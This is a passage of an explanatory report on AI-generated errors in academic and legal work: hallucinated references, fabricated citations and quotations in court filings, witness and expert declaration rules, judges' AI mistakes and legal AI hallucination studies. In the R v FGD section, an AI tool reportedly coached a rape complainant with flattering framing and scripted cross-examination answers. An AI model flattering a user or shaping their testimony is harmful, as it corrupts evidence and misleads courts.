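Assuming the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. Most of the affected papers contained only a few, which suggests that many authors accepted some AI suggestions without checking them and relatively few submitted wholly fabricated reference lists. Authors with few earlier publications were more likely to cite works that do not exist.

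A second audit produced much lower numbers. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* in which Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked 97 million citations on PubMed Central. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. This rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Both teams found that the problem is growing, but they differ on its size. Topaz's team found just over 4,000 fabricated references in total, while Zhao's team estimated about twice that number on PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. The difference probably comes from their methods. Zhao's team measured an unexplained increase and could not identify which references were fake, so anything else that made real works harder to find after 2022 would inflate its estimate. Topaz's team counted specific references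 it judged to be fabricated and probably missed some, so its figure of one in 277 is the safer minimum.

Existing checks in science remove few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that were later published in journals and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained after editing and peer review. According to Bove, publishers had not retracted 98.4% of the affected biomedical papers when Topaz's team did its audit.

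Zhao and colleagues think such errors are probably more common and harder to detect in legal filings, but their data cannot test this. Litigation gives opponents a reason to check citations. Avianca's lawyers looked up the cases in *Mata* because they wanted to win, whereas a peer reviewer gains nothing by looking up 50 references. But many self-represented litigants file documents that no editor or colleague has read.

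arXiv has since made its penalties tougher. In 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references. After the ban, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept their papers before arXiv will post them. This resembles a suspension followed by supervised practice. It also spares arXiv from having to prove that anyone intended to deceive, but at the 2025 detection rate most offenders would escape it.

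Journals' disclosure rules have worked about as poorly as the Canadian Federal Court's. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (He and Bu, 2026) examined 5,114 journals, about 70% of which had adopted AI policies, most of them requiring disclosure. AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. The study also searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed AI use. Some of the other authors hadn't used AI, and some journals didn't require disclosure. But even if only a tenth of the papers had involved AI, the disclosure rate among them would be about 1%.

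Asking each author directly seems to work better. Bove reports that at one American medical journal, 36% of papers contained some AI-generated text, and 9% of researchers disclosed using AI when the journal prompted them before submission. If all of those researchers were among the 36%, only about a quarter of those who should have disclosed AI use did so, even when asked. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things, but it supports rules like Judge Wang's in Colorado, which require every filer to say whether they used AI.

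## Rules for witnesses, experts, judges and arbitrators

A witness's memory cannot be checked the way a citation can. Suppose a witness writes, "I think the light was amber," and ChatGPT changes this to "I clearly recall that the light was amber." The witness may approve the new sentence without noticing that it overstates their certainty, and may later remember the event that way. The other side can compare the statement with the original wording only if someone kept the first draft.

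Courts have tried to keep AI out of the substance of witness statements because a statement is useful only if it records what the witness personally saw or heard. Many of them allow AI in legal argument, where lawyers can properly adopt an argument that someone else wrote once they have checked its sources.

### Two English cases about witnesses

In April 2026 the High Court in Leeds decided *Godwin v Godwin*, in which two people without lawyers disputed what should happen to a dead person's body. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements* quotes the judge's reasoning. The defendant and his former wife had each disclosed that a "digital assistant" had helped with the grammar, spelling and presentation of their witness statements. They insisted that the assistant, ChatGPT, had not added, removed or rearranged any words, but the court never received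 their first drafts. Judge Klein could not rule out that ChatGPT had supplied even the phrase "digital assistant", and he treated both witnesses' evidence with caution.

It was enough that Klein could not be sure the statements were in the witnesses' own words, so he did not have to establish what ChatGPT had changed. This avoids a long argument about software, but it worked only because the witnesses had mentioned the "digital assistant"; otherwise, the judge might never have asked.

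The Court of Appeal's *R v FGD* (2026) dealt with a witness who used AI to prepare for questioning. The complainant in a rape trial was the only prosecution witness. During the trial, a search of the complainant's phone revealed a summary of their account, followed by 24 questions that a defence lawyer might ask, with suggested answers. The complainant said they had "put stuff into AI" to prepare for court. In its introduction, the AI wrote that it would show "how strong and consistent your account actually is".

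The trial judge ruled that this was coaching, which English law forbids, and halted the case because he thought a fair trial had become impossible. On June 4 the Court of Appeal reversed his decision and ordered a retrial. The complainant had apparently given their main account in a recorded police interview years earlier, before using AI, so only the answers in cross-examination were in doubt. The court also noted that human coaching usually happens in private and leaves no full record, whereas a jury could read everything the AI had suggested.

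A saved chat can therefore make AI coaching easier to investigate than a conversation with a friend. But the jury would still have to judge how far the suggestions had changed the answers, which the witness might not know. Lady Justice May said that courts should firmly discourage all witnesses from using AI to prepare their evidence. She asked the police, prosecutors and the committee that writes criminal procedure rules to consider regulating this use.

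### The Civil Justice Council's proposals

The Civil Justice Council (CJC), which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, was already working on rules for civil cases. It agreed to set up a working group in January 2025, according to its page *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. That was five months before the High Court warned lawyers in *Ayinde*, England's best-known case of fabricated citations, so the group was not a response to that case. The group's eight members included two senior judges and representatives of the Bar Council and the Law Society.

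The group's task was to consider whether rules were needed to govern lawyers' use of AI in preparing court documents. The group had its terms of reference widened to include experts' own use of AI. The terms did not cover judges, litigants in person or deliberately false evidence.

The group published an interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), on February 17 and took comments until April 14. It issued an update in June and its final report, with 15 recommendations, on October 29. The process took 21 months, but it let the group change its proposals in response to objections. As of December 1, the Civil Procedure Rule Committee had the recommendations but had not yet adopted them.

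The final report treats each kind of document differently:

- **Legal arguments and pleadings.** Lawyers would not have to make a general declaration about AI or name their tools.
- **Witness statements.** A witness of fact would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the statement's substantive content.
- **Expert reports.** An expert would declare any AI use that had generated or influenced the report's substance, in enough detail for the other side and the court to test it.

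Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* describes these recommendations and another for a practice direction focused on the risks of each use. The group also wanted the CJC and the rule committee to urgently consider guidance for litigants in person. It rejected a requirement to ask the court's permission before using AI, as Carolino (2026) reported in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*.

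The interim report said lawyers' arguments need no declaration because a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for each document, and the court can already punish one who relies on fictitious material. AI is also becoming so common in legal software that lawyers may soon find it hard to tell when they have used it. The group worried that declarations would raise more questions and cause delay, and that naming the tool might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software. Canada's experience with lawyers' declarations supports the group's caution.

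Witness statements already had stricter rules. Under the practice direction for trial statements in England's business courts, a lawyer may draft the statement but should take its content from a record of what the witness said. The interim report concluded that using AI for anything beyond tasks such as transcription would conflict with this. Its approach to translation was less strict, and one of its questions was whether parties could use public translation software if they named it, because the other side could check the result against the original, which is not possible with a witness's memory.

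Experts can legitimately base an opinion on AI output, so the CJC wants them to explain their use of AI rather than avoid it. The interim report cites a 2025 survey in which 20% of 525 expert witnesses said they had used AI in that role. It also cites *Kohls v. Ellison*, a Minnesota case about a deepfake law, in which Jeff Hancock, a Stanford expert on misinformation, used GPT-4o to help draft a declaration that cited articles that do not exist. The judge excluded the declaration in January 2025.

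The New York case *Matter of Weber* (2024) shows what an expert's declaration might reveal. An expert had checked his damages calculations with Microsoft's Copilot but could not remember his prompts. The law firm Ashurst notes that this undermined his evidence. The judge put a simple investment question to Copilot on three court computers and got three slightly different answers. If the expert had recorded his prompts, the other side could at least have repeated them.

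### What counts as influence

Under the interim report's proposal, a lawyer would have declared that AI had not generated the content of a witness statement, "including by way of altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. The final report replaced this list with the word "influenced" and made the witness responsible for the declaration.

Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reported complaints from lawyers that even routine preparation and research might count as influence. A project manager might ask AI to summarise 300 old emails before writing a statement about a delayed building. If the summary omits a warning from the manager's own team, the manager may leave it out of the statement too, despite typing every word. It is unclear whether the manager could honestly sign the declaration about AI. Reading a colleague's summary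 could have the same effect, but would not require such a declaration.

The working group chose broad wording because it cared about "the result of such use", not the tool, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). It wanted to protect the integrity of the evidence and ensure witnesses gave it in their own words. A test based on results allows spellcheckers and still applies when software changes. But witnesses may find it hard to apply, because people often do not notice what has influenced their memory.

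Some lawyers doubted that the benefits of a declaration would justify the effort. Legal Futures reported that the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers agreed that AI should not change a statement's meaning, but warned that declarations could cause side disputes, cost and delay. Doughty Street Chambers questioned whether courts could identify forbidden AI use without an admission, an audit trail or some obvious sign. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* reported that the working group had accepted in its June update that many of the concerns were not new. Statements of truth and cross-examination already deal with witnesses whose lawyers or friends have shaped their words.

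A declaration might work better here than in the Federal Court of Canada. Every witness would have to sign it, as every filer must under Judge Wang's rule in Colorado, and a lawyer would probably explain it first. Keeping the first draft or a recording of the interview would make the declaration easier to check. But a declaration covers only the statement. The complainant in *FGD* used AI long after giving their main account, so a similar declaration signed with that account would have been true.

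### Ireland, Northern Ireland and New South Wales

Ireland already requires a declaration like the one in the CJC's interim report. Since September 1, 2026, High Court witnesses there have had to declare near the start of their statements that generative AI did not produce the substantive content. The declaration also rules out using AI to alter or rephrase the evidence, according to the Dublin Solicitors Bar Association's *New High Court Practice Direction HC142* (2026).

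The Irish direction followed an appeal in which someone had filed AI-generated submissions citing non-existent authorities (McNicholas, 2026, *AI in High Court Documents*). The judges responded with a rule that goes well beyond the visible problem by also covering witnesses and experts.

Northern Ireland's Lady Chief Justice signed a practice direction for civil cases on November 23, 2026. According to Keers, in *Where the burden falls, Northern Ireland's new AI Practice Direction*, it requires new declarations from witnesses and experts, and people who prepare legal arguments must verify those arguments. Judges can also order anyone involved to disclose whether and how they used AI. Irish Legal News' *Lady Chief Justice issues practice direction on the use of AI* reports that checking AI output with another AI system is not enough. Keers worries about litigants in person, who have the same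 duties as everyone else but may lack the means to meet them.

New South Wales has the strictest of these rules. Under the Supreme Court's practice note SC Gen 23, in force since February 2025, AI must not generate the content of affidavits or witness statements, and each document must state that AI did not generate its content. In exceptional cases, a party can ask permission to use AI for an exhibit. Experts also need permission to use AI to draft a report. The note allows AI in written submissions if the author verifies that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant.

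| Place | Witnesses of fact | Experts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Declare that AI did not generate or influence the substance | Explain AI that generated or influenced the substance | Proposal before the rule committee |
| Ireland (High Court) | Declare that AI did not generate, alter or rephrase the evidence | Direction covers their reports | In force since September 1, 2026 |
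| Northern Ireland | Make a declaration about AI | Make a declaration about AI | In force from January 6, 2027 |
| New South Wales (Supreme Court) | Must not use AI for the content, and must say so | Need permission before drafting with AI | In force since February 2025 |

Requiring permission lets a judge decide before AI has affected the evidence, but it takes up court time, and anyone willing to hide their AI use can ignore the rule. A ban on rephrasing is clearer than a ban on influence, but it also stops people with little education or a learning difficulty from using AI to express themselves more clearly, a benefit that Doughty Street Chambers mentions. A judge could allow such help in particular cases if the witness also supplied the original text.

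### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

The main American proposal concerns machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to explain it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who offers an expert's opinion must show that it will probably help the court, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods, reliably applied. A party who offers a program's output without an expert might avoid that test. For example, a musician could submit an AI system's conclusion that a rival's song is substantially similar to the musician's own.

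Proposed Rule 707 would require such output to meet Rule 702's requirements. It would exempt simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers. The federal judiciary published the draft in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Only the Justice Department's representative had voted against the draft in the advisory committee.

Rule 707 was not in force in early December 2026, and its prospects look poor because the judiciary's work on AI rules has stalled. If adopted, it would leave many problems unsolved. It would not apply to a witness whose memory AI had influenced, because a person would be giving the evidence. It also would not help courts decide whether a recording is a deepfake. The advisory committee drafted a separate rule on deepfakes but held it back.

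### Errors by judges

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers on the losing side pointed out serious errors. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had refused to dismiss a lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. His decision contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of cases. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who were not parties, misquoted the law and cited a case that does not exist.

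Neither judge publicly blamed AI at first. In October, after Senator Chuck Grassley asked for an explanation, Neals disclosed that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' policy. Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool, to help draft the order. Both judges said their staff had released drafts before the usual checks.

The two judges had made much the same mistake as Peter LoDuca in *Mata*. But an error in a ruling can do more harm, because it changes people's rights immediately and other courts may rely on it. Wingate afterwards required that a second law clerk review every draft and that copies of all cited cases be attached. The attached copies resemble the "authentication folder" that Ryan Walter later proposed for lawyers' briefs.

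Judges can also copy false citations from lawyers, as happened in Hannah Payne's case in Georgia. Damien Charlotin's database is a poor guide to how often judges make such mistakes, because it relies mainly on decisions in which a court describes an error. A judge who has made one may replace the ruling without giving a reason.

### Courts' policies on their own use of AI

Several courts had adopted policies before Neals and Wingate withdrew their rulings. In December 2023, on the day it issued its first disclosure notice, the Federal Court of Canada promised not to use AI to make judgments or orders without first consulting the public. In guidelines issued in November 2024, New South Wales told judges not to use generative AI to write their reasons or analyse evidence.

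California's judicial council adopted a rule on July 18, 2025, five days before Neals withdrew his decision. It gave every state court that allowed generative AI until December 15 to adopt a policy covering confidentiality, bias and checking for errors. The rule does not apply to the use of AI that matters most to litigants, which is its use by judges when deciding cases. Only a separate advisory standard covers that.

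The High Court of Kerala, in southern India, published a stricter policy for its district courts the next day. It bars judges and staff from using AI to reach findings or decide cases, limits them to approved tools, and requires courts to record each use and how a person checked it. Those who break the policy can face disciplinary proceedings. Such a record would help to investigate an error like Wingate's by showing which tool a clerk had used and who had reviewed the result.

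US federal courts received interim guidance on July 31, 2025, eight days after Neals withdrew his ruling. The guidance allows judges to use AI, warns them against delegating core judicial functions to it, and encourages each court to write its own policy. A task force had been working on the subject since earlier that year, so the two errors probably did not prompt the guidance, though they made it more urgent.

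Courts have continued to publish such policies in 2026. The County Court of Victoria issued a practice note for court users and separate guidelines for its judges, according to Hall & Wilcox's *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI* (2026). In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated October 9, allows AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". The judiciary also promises strict safeguards and robust testing.

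### Guidance for arbitrators

Arbitrators are private decision-makers whom the parties to a dispute choose or agree to accept. Their awards are usually confidential, and courts rarely reconsider their merits. An arbitrator who relies on an invented case may therefore do lasting damage that no one outside the dispute learns about.

The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a London-based professional body, published guidelines on AI in March 2025 and updated them that September. They let arbitrators use AI for support but not to make decisions, and encourage them to consult the parties first. Under the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's 2024 guidelines, arbitrators should tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the case record. This gives each side a chance to correct an error before the award. The guidelines do not normally bind anyone unless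 the parties adopt them.

In April 2025 a consumer, John LaPaglia, asked a federal court in California to set aside an award in favour of the games company Valve, alleging that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to write it. His evidence was weak. The arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT to write something else, and LaPaglia said the award contained facts that were not in the record. His lawyers had also asked ChatGPT whether AI had written part of the award, which is no more reliable than Schwartz asking it about *Varghese*. If arbitrators have no duty to disclose AI use or keep records, a losing party may have little else to rely on.

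### Who enforces a rule against the rule-maker

Rule 11 covers lawyers and parties, so nobody can use it to fine a judge for signing an order that cites fake cases. An appeal can correct the result, but only if a party notices the error and can afford to challenge it. A lawyer who suspects a judge used AI also has to consider how the judge will react to the accusation, since the judge may still be deciding the client's case.

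People can file misconduct complaints against US federal judges, but other judges handle them. A panel can reprimand the judge or temporarily stop assigning them new cases. Only Congress can remove a federal judge, by impeachment. Senator Grassley obtained explanations from Judges Neals and Wingate by writing to them, but a senator cannot discipline a judge.

Enforcement is easier when a separate or higher body does it. Kerala's High Court supervises the district courts that its policy binds, but the policy does not cover the High Court's own judges. In 2023 Brazil's National Council of Justice, which includes members who are not judges, began investigating a federal judge over a ruling that cited invented precedents from ChatGPT. In England one judge, Sir Colin Birss, chaired the CJC's group on court documents and also issued the statement on judges' own use of AI, according to Scottish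 Legal News' *Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*.

Courts could make outside checks easier while keeping their independence by publishing logs like Kerala's, with confidential details removed, and by stating the reason whenever they withdraw a ruling. Parties would then find out about an AI error without having to prove it. LaPaglia had to try to prove one, and the lawyers in the New Jersey and Mississippi cases could not do so until a senator intervened.

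## Which failures the rules catch and which they miss

Someone has to notice an AI error before anyone can correct or punish it, whether a judge or a lawyer made it. The use of AI in court work can go wrong in at least seven ways, listed here roughly from the easiest to notice to the hardest: fabricated citations, invented quotations, misrepresented authority, omitted contrary authority, weak reasoning, leaks of confidential material, and more filings than courts can process.

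### Errors that a reader can look up

Liu and colleagues give the example of a Nevada case in which a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a case that does not exist. A free search exposes an error like this in a minute or two.

An invented quotation takes longer to find when the source is real. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a man appealed against part of his sentence for drug offences. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI assistant, to produce a first draft of the brief, which Howe then worked on for six hours. The brief quoted two real cases and the official commentary on sentencing, but none of the three quotations appears in its source. The judges first became suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". They removed Howe from the case, refused to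 pay him for the appeal and sent their opinion to the Kentucky bar's disciplinary clerk.

Misrepresented legal authority can remain in a brief even after someone points it out. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute about paying legal fees in advance, Richard Rollo, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, filed a brief on January 22, 2026, that he had revised with generative AI. Five days later, according to Will (2026) in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the defendants reported fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, Rollo's side filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks around the false statements of law but kept the statements.

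One of them cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the idea that people who manage a business for others almost always have a financial stake in its success. Vice Chancellor Lori Will, the judge, found no such idea in *Perconti*, which is about spending company money on oneself. Rollo's side had insisted that its authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". In November the judge ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 but did not penalise his firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

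The corrected brief would probably have passed a check that every cited case exists. Rollo's side had also disclosed the use of AI by then, but the brief still contained errors, which the defendants' lawyers found by reading the cases.

### Errors with nothing to look up

A brief that leaves out a precedent unfavourable to the client may contain no false statements. Howe's brief in *Farris* cited such a precedent but misstated its outcome. It said that in an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*, the Sixth Circuit had reversed the kind of sentence increase Farris was challenging, when the court had upheld it. The judges found the error by reading *Washington*. If CoCounsel had left the case out, they would have had no citation to check.

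Clear examples of AI omitting a contrary case are hard to find, either because such omissions are rare or because nobody notices them. The ABA's candour rule requires lawyers to disclose binding authority directly against their client's position, but only if they know of it and the other side has not mentioned it. A lawyer who leaves the research to AI may never learn of such authority.

Weak reasoning is harder still to detect. Hicks describes tests that Harvey, a legal AI company, ran on AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. A citator would show that a decision had been set aside, but only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to spot a needless concession.

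*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that a model may build on a user's mistaken legal premise. Someone without a lawyer who asks for help suing under the wrong statute could receive a clear argument, with real citations, that cannot succeed.

A leak of confidential material leaves no trace in the filed document. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an investigation of a US Justice Department lawyer who uploaded confidential files to a public AI platform. The files included two documents under a court's protective order and employees' personal information, some of it medical. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people who work in public defence and found that confidentiality was their main concern about AI.

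Excessive volume differs from the other failures because it can occur without an error in any filing. A single overlong document is easy to spot, but it is difficult to show that AI has increased the total number of filings.

### What each kind of rule can do

The ratings below are judgements of how well each kind of rule deals with each failure, assuming courts enforce it about as well as they do now.

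| Failure mode | Disclosure | Certification | Checks at filing | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | Weak | Good if the filer really checks | Good | Good once someone notices |
| Invented quotation | Weak | Good if it covers quotations | Fair; needs the full text | Good once someone notices |
| Misrepresented authority | Weak | Fair if it covers support for the argument | Fair; needs careful reading | Fair |
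| Omitted contrary authority | None | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Weak reasoning | None | Weak | None | Only for arguments with no serious basis |
| Leak of confidential material | Weak | Fair if it covers confidentiality | None | Good, but few leaks come to light |
| Too many filings | None | Weak | Fair, through page limits | Weak |

Disclosure rules are weak even against fabricated citations, because a disclosure only prompts readers to check the citations, and in Canada's Federal Court hardly anyone disclosed. The rules help a little against leaks if lawyers have to name the tool, since an opponent may then learn that confidential documents could have gone into a consumer chatbot, though not whether they did.

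Certification is rated "fair" against leaks mainly because of Judge Vaden's certificate on confidential business information. But a lawyer who does not know what happens to uploaded text may sign a false certificate in good faith.

Sanctions work less well against misrepresented authority than against fabricated citations because lawyers can honestly disagree about what a case means. The decision about *Perconti* was easy for Will because the case did not contain the idea it was cited for. In other cases, a judge has to decide whether a lawyer described the authority falsely or just read it optimistically, and may hesitate to punish an optimistic reading.

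Software that checks citations looks up only the cases a brief cites, so it misses contrary decisions the brief leaves out. It could search for those decisions, but it would have to identify which ones are binding and close enough to matter. The other side's lawyer, if there is one, is better placed to do this and has a reason to.

Certification might slightly reduce the volume of filings by making people spend time reading the cases they cite. It would not slow down anyone who signs without reading them. Courts can bar a persistent litigant from filing without permission, but only one person at a time.

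### When the legal database writes the answer

Some rules treat established legal databases as safe. Judge Boyko in Ohio exempted information from legal search engines such as Westlaw, and the Orlando order exempted their "traditional" use. Some employers do the same. One public defender told Cheong and colleagues that the office's advice on AI was to "stay away from it outside of Lexis or Westlaw".

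The databases' AI tools are meant to be safer than ordinary chatbots because they use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a collection of legal documents and a language model then writes an answer based on the results. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested Lexis+ AI and two products from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. In the tests, run in 2024, each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4 did so 43% of the time, according to Cheong and colleagues. *Hallucination-Free?* counted both wrong answers and answers whose sources did not support them, so these are not rates of invented cases.

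The tools also differed in how often they were useful. The 2024 version of *Hallucination-Free?* reported that Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. A tool that often declines to answer can have a low hallucination rate without being much help.

These figures are out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study did not cover CoCounsel or Lexis's Protégé, which came out in 2025, and that Lexis+ AI's answers were changing during testing.

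Newer results are better but do not cover the same products. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI found that legal and general AI systems were at least as accurate as lawyers on research questions, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). An earlier Vals report tested CoCounsel, but on tasks such as summarising documents. There seems to be no public test of CoCounsel or Protégé comparable to the 2024 study.

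In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight research systems in August, each combining a search method with a language model. They asked 317 questions about the EU's data protection law and Luxembourg's civil law, then checked every claim in the answers. The worst system made at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 48.3% of its answers on data protection. The best, which used GPT-5 with a keyword search, did so in 20.1% of its answers on data protection and 8.3% of those on civil law.

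Only 1.5% of the best system's claims about data protection were faulty, but its answers averaged 17.9 claims, so the errors added up. If errors were independent, about 24% of answers would contain at least one, close to the 20.1% that Das and colleagues found. When they gave GPT-5 a different search method, the share of faulty answers on data protection rose to 36.2%, so search quality matters as well as the model.

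The systems also had particular trouble with questions based on a false assumption. They generally did better on questions that legal experts typically ask than on those that citizens or officials typically ask, so a litigant without a lawyer may get worse answers than a lawyer using the same tool.

Retrieval makes invented cases less likely because the model works from real ones. The model can still misquote or misdescribe them, as CoCounsel did in *Farris*. Under a rule like Boyko's, Howe could have argued that his draft was exempt because it came from a legal search engine. The exemption would then cover a tool whose typical errors are ones a simple lookup misses. Demir mentions a similar case from October 2026, in which someone admitted to a federal court that they had not checked legal claims supplied by one of Westlaw's AI tools.

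In August, Thomson Reuters (2026) acknowledged that a fabricated case is relatively easy to recognise once someone tries to verify it, while a real case that does not support the claim can be more dangerous. A better exemption would depend on what the software does. It would cover searching a database and reading the opinions, but not using text written by the database's AI.

### Proving that AI adds to the caseload

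The number of civil cases in US state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. Diane Robinson of the National Center for State Courts said that court administrators did not know whether AI was responsible. Contract disputes drove the increases in both 2022 and 2023, although ChatGPT was not released until the end of November 2022. Debt collectors file many contract cases in bulk, so the rise may have little to do with people using chatbots.

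A more direct method is to look for AI-written text in the filings. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published on November 19, 2026, describes a study of complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit) in four state courts. In Santa Clara County, California, the share of examined complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026.

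The same researchers found that one AI detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and many standard phrases, which leaves fewer differences for a detector to find, and commercial detectors may not have been trained on legal documents. The researchers needed filings of known origin to choose sensible settings, so they used filings in which judges had found hallucinations as examples of AI writing. They then estimated how many complaints were closer to these than to filings from before ChatGPT. This method could miss some people who use AI carefully, because their text may look different. The researchers call their estimates conservative.

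To measure whether AI has increased the number of cases, researchers need to know how many cases people would have filed without it. Even a perfect AI detector would not be enough, because some people who drafted a complaint with AI would have sued anyway, perhaps with a handwritten form.

The best evidence on this comes from *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), which examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For two decades, about 11% of cases involved self-represented litigants, but the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The rise was concentrated in types of case where a plaintiff mainly needs to tell a clear story, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and was absent from complex types such as patents. In early 2026, a detector flagged AI text in 18% of a sample of complaints. It had wrongly flagged only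 one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT.

Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise. Everyone gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, so they had no comparison group without it. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* also warns that detectors wrongly flag non-native English speakers and miss paraphrased AI text. *The New Pro Se* (2026) also found more AI-like complaints, using a different method based on features such as vocabulary and sentence length, but it describes its measure as a proxy for AI use. The timing and the kinds of case still make AI a likely cause of part of the increase.

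Self-represented cases from the second quarter of 2025 generated 158% more docket entries per court in their first six months than such cases did before generative AI. Each entry is a motion, response, order or other event that may need a judge's or clerk's attention. The cause of this extra work is less clear. Shah and Levy found little change in the quality of the cases, judging by their outcomes, so some of the extra volume may come from people with reasonable claims who could not previously have brought them.

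### Five pages for people without lawyers

In England, Sir Colin Birss proposed responding to long AI-written documents by limiting litigants in person to perhaps five pages for explaining their case. He made the proposal shortly before he became Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice. *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026) reported it in October. One litigant in person had recently filed a 300-page skeleton argument, a document meant to summarise a case. Birss noted that England's highest courts already have page limits, while the lower ones generally do not.

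A page limit applies whether or not anyone used AI, so a court can enforce it without an AI detector. Litigants in person, many of whom would never see a lawyer, can also still use AI, which Birss recognised often helps them explain their case more clearly.

But a limit on the main document would not reduce the number of cases or motions, which is where Shah and Levy found the growth in American courts. Birss's proposal would also let litigants attach as many exhibits as they liked, so some might move their arguments into the exhibits. A litigant can easily ask AI to cut 300 pages to five, but one who does not understand the law may not notice if it removes the best point.

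### Why people check less as tools improve

Automation complacency is the tendency to watch a machine less closely when it usually works. Suppose a lawyer checks ten AI-supplied citations in every brief. With the GPT-3.5 versions that Liu and colleagues tested, the lawyer would find two or three fakes each time. With the best version from mid-2024, which fabricated 1.23% of its citations, the lawyer would find one fake in about every eight briefs. If the rate fell to one in 1,000, the lawyer might check 100 briefs before finding one, and most people would probably stop checking long before that.

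A better tool can let more errors through if lawyers check its output less carefully. In a made-up example, an early tool invents 250 of every 1,000 citations and a suspicious lawyer finds 96% of them, so 10 reach the court. A later tool invents only 20, but the lawyer has come to trust it and finds just 20% of them, so 16 reach the court. A court therefore cannot judge its risk from the tool's error rate alone.

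Checking less can also be a rational choice. If a tool fabricates one citation in 1,000, a brief with ten citations has about a 1% chance of containing a fake. Even if courts caught every fake and imposed a $15,000 fine, the expected penalty would be about $150, less than the $600 of a lawyer's time that checking ten citations cost in the earlier example. A fine large enough to make checking worthwhile with an error-prone tool may therefore be too small when the tool is more accurate.

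Lawyers could also become complacent within a single document. Restrepo and colleagues argue that several correct passages may lead a lawyer to relax just before the first fabrication, but they did not test how lawyers behave. No experiment seems to have measured complacency among lawyers checking citations.

The court cases are consistent with complacency but don't prove it. Howe had practised for 40 years without being disciplined, and spent hours on the draft without reading the cases closely enough to notice that one had been decided the other way. Rollo knew more about AI than most lawyers. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool he used, according to Brinsa, but left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) quotes Damien Charlotin as saying that the problem arises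 because AI is "just too good — but not perfect".

Birss said people can use AI without trusting it, but "have to remember that you're not trusting it". That is hard to remember when nothing has gone wrong for months. A law firm could make it easier by occasionally planting a false citation in an internal draft to see whether anyone finds it.

### Why invented cases were a sensible place to start

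As predicted, most court orders on AI in 2023 addressed the visible features of *Mata*, namely AI-written briefs and false citations. The Tenth Circuit's rule now also covers quotations and whether cases support the argument, and professional guidance covers confidentiality and contrary authority. But courts' AI rules still do little about omissions, weak reasoning or the number of filings.

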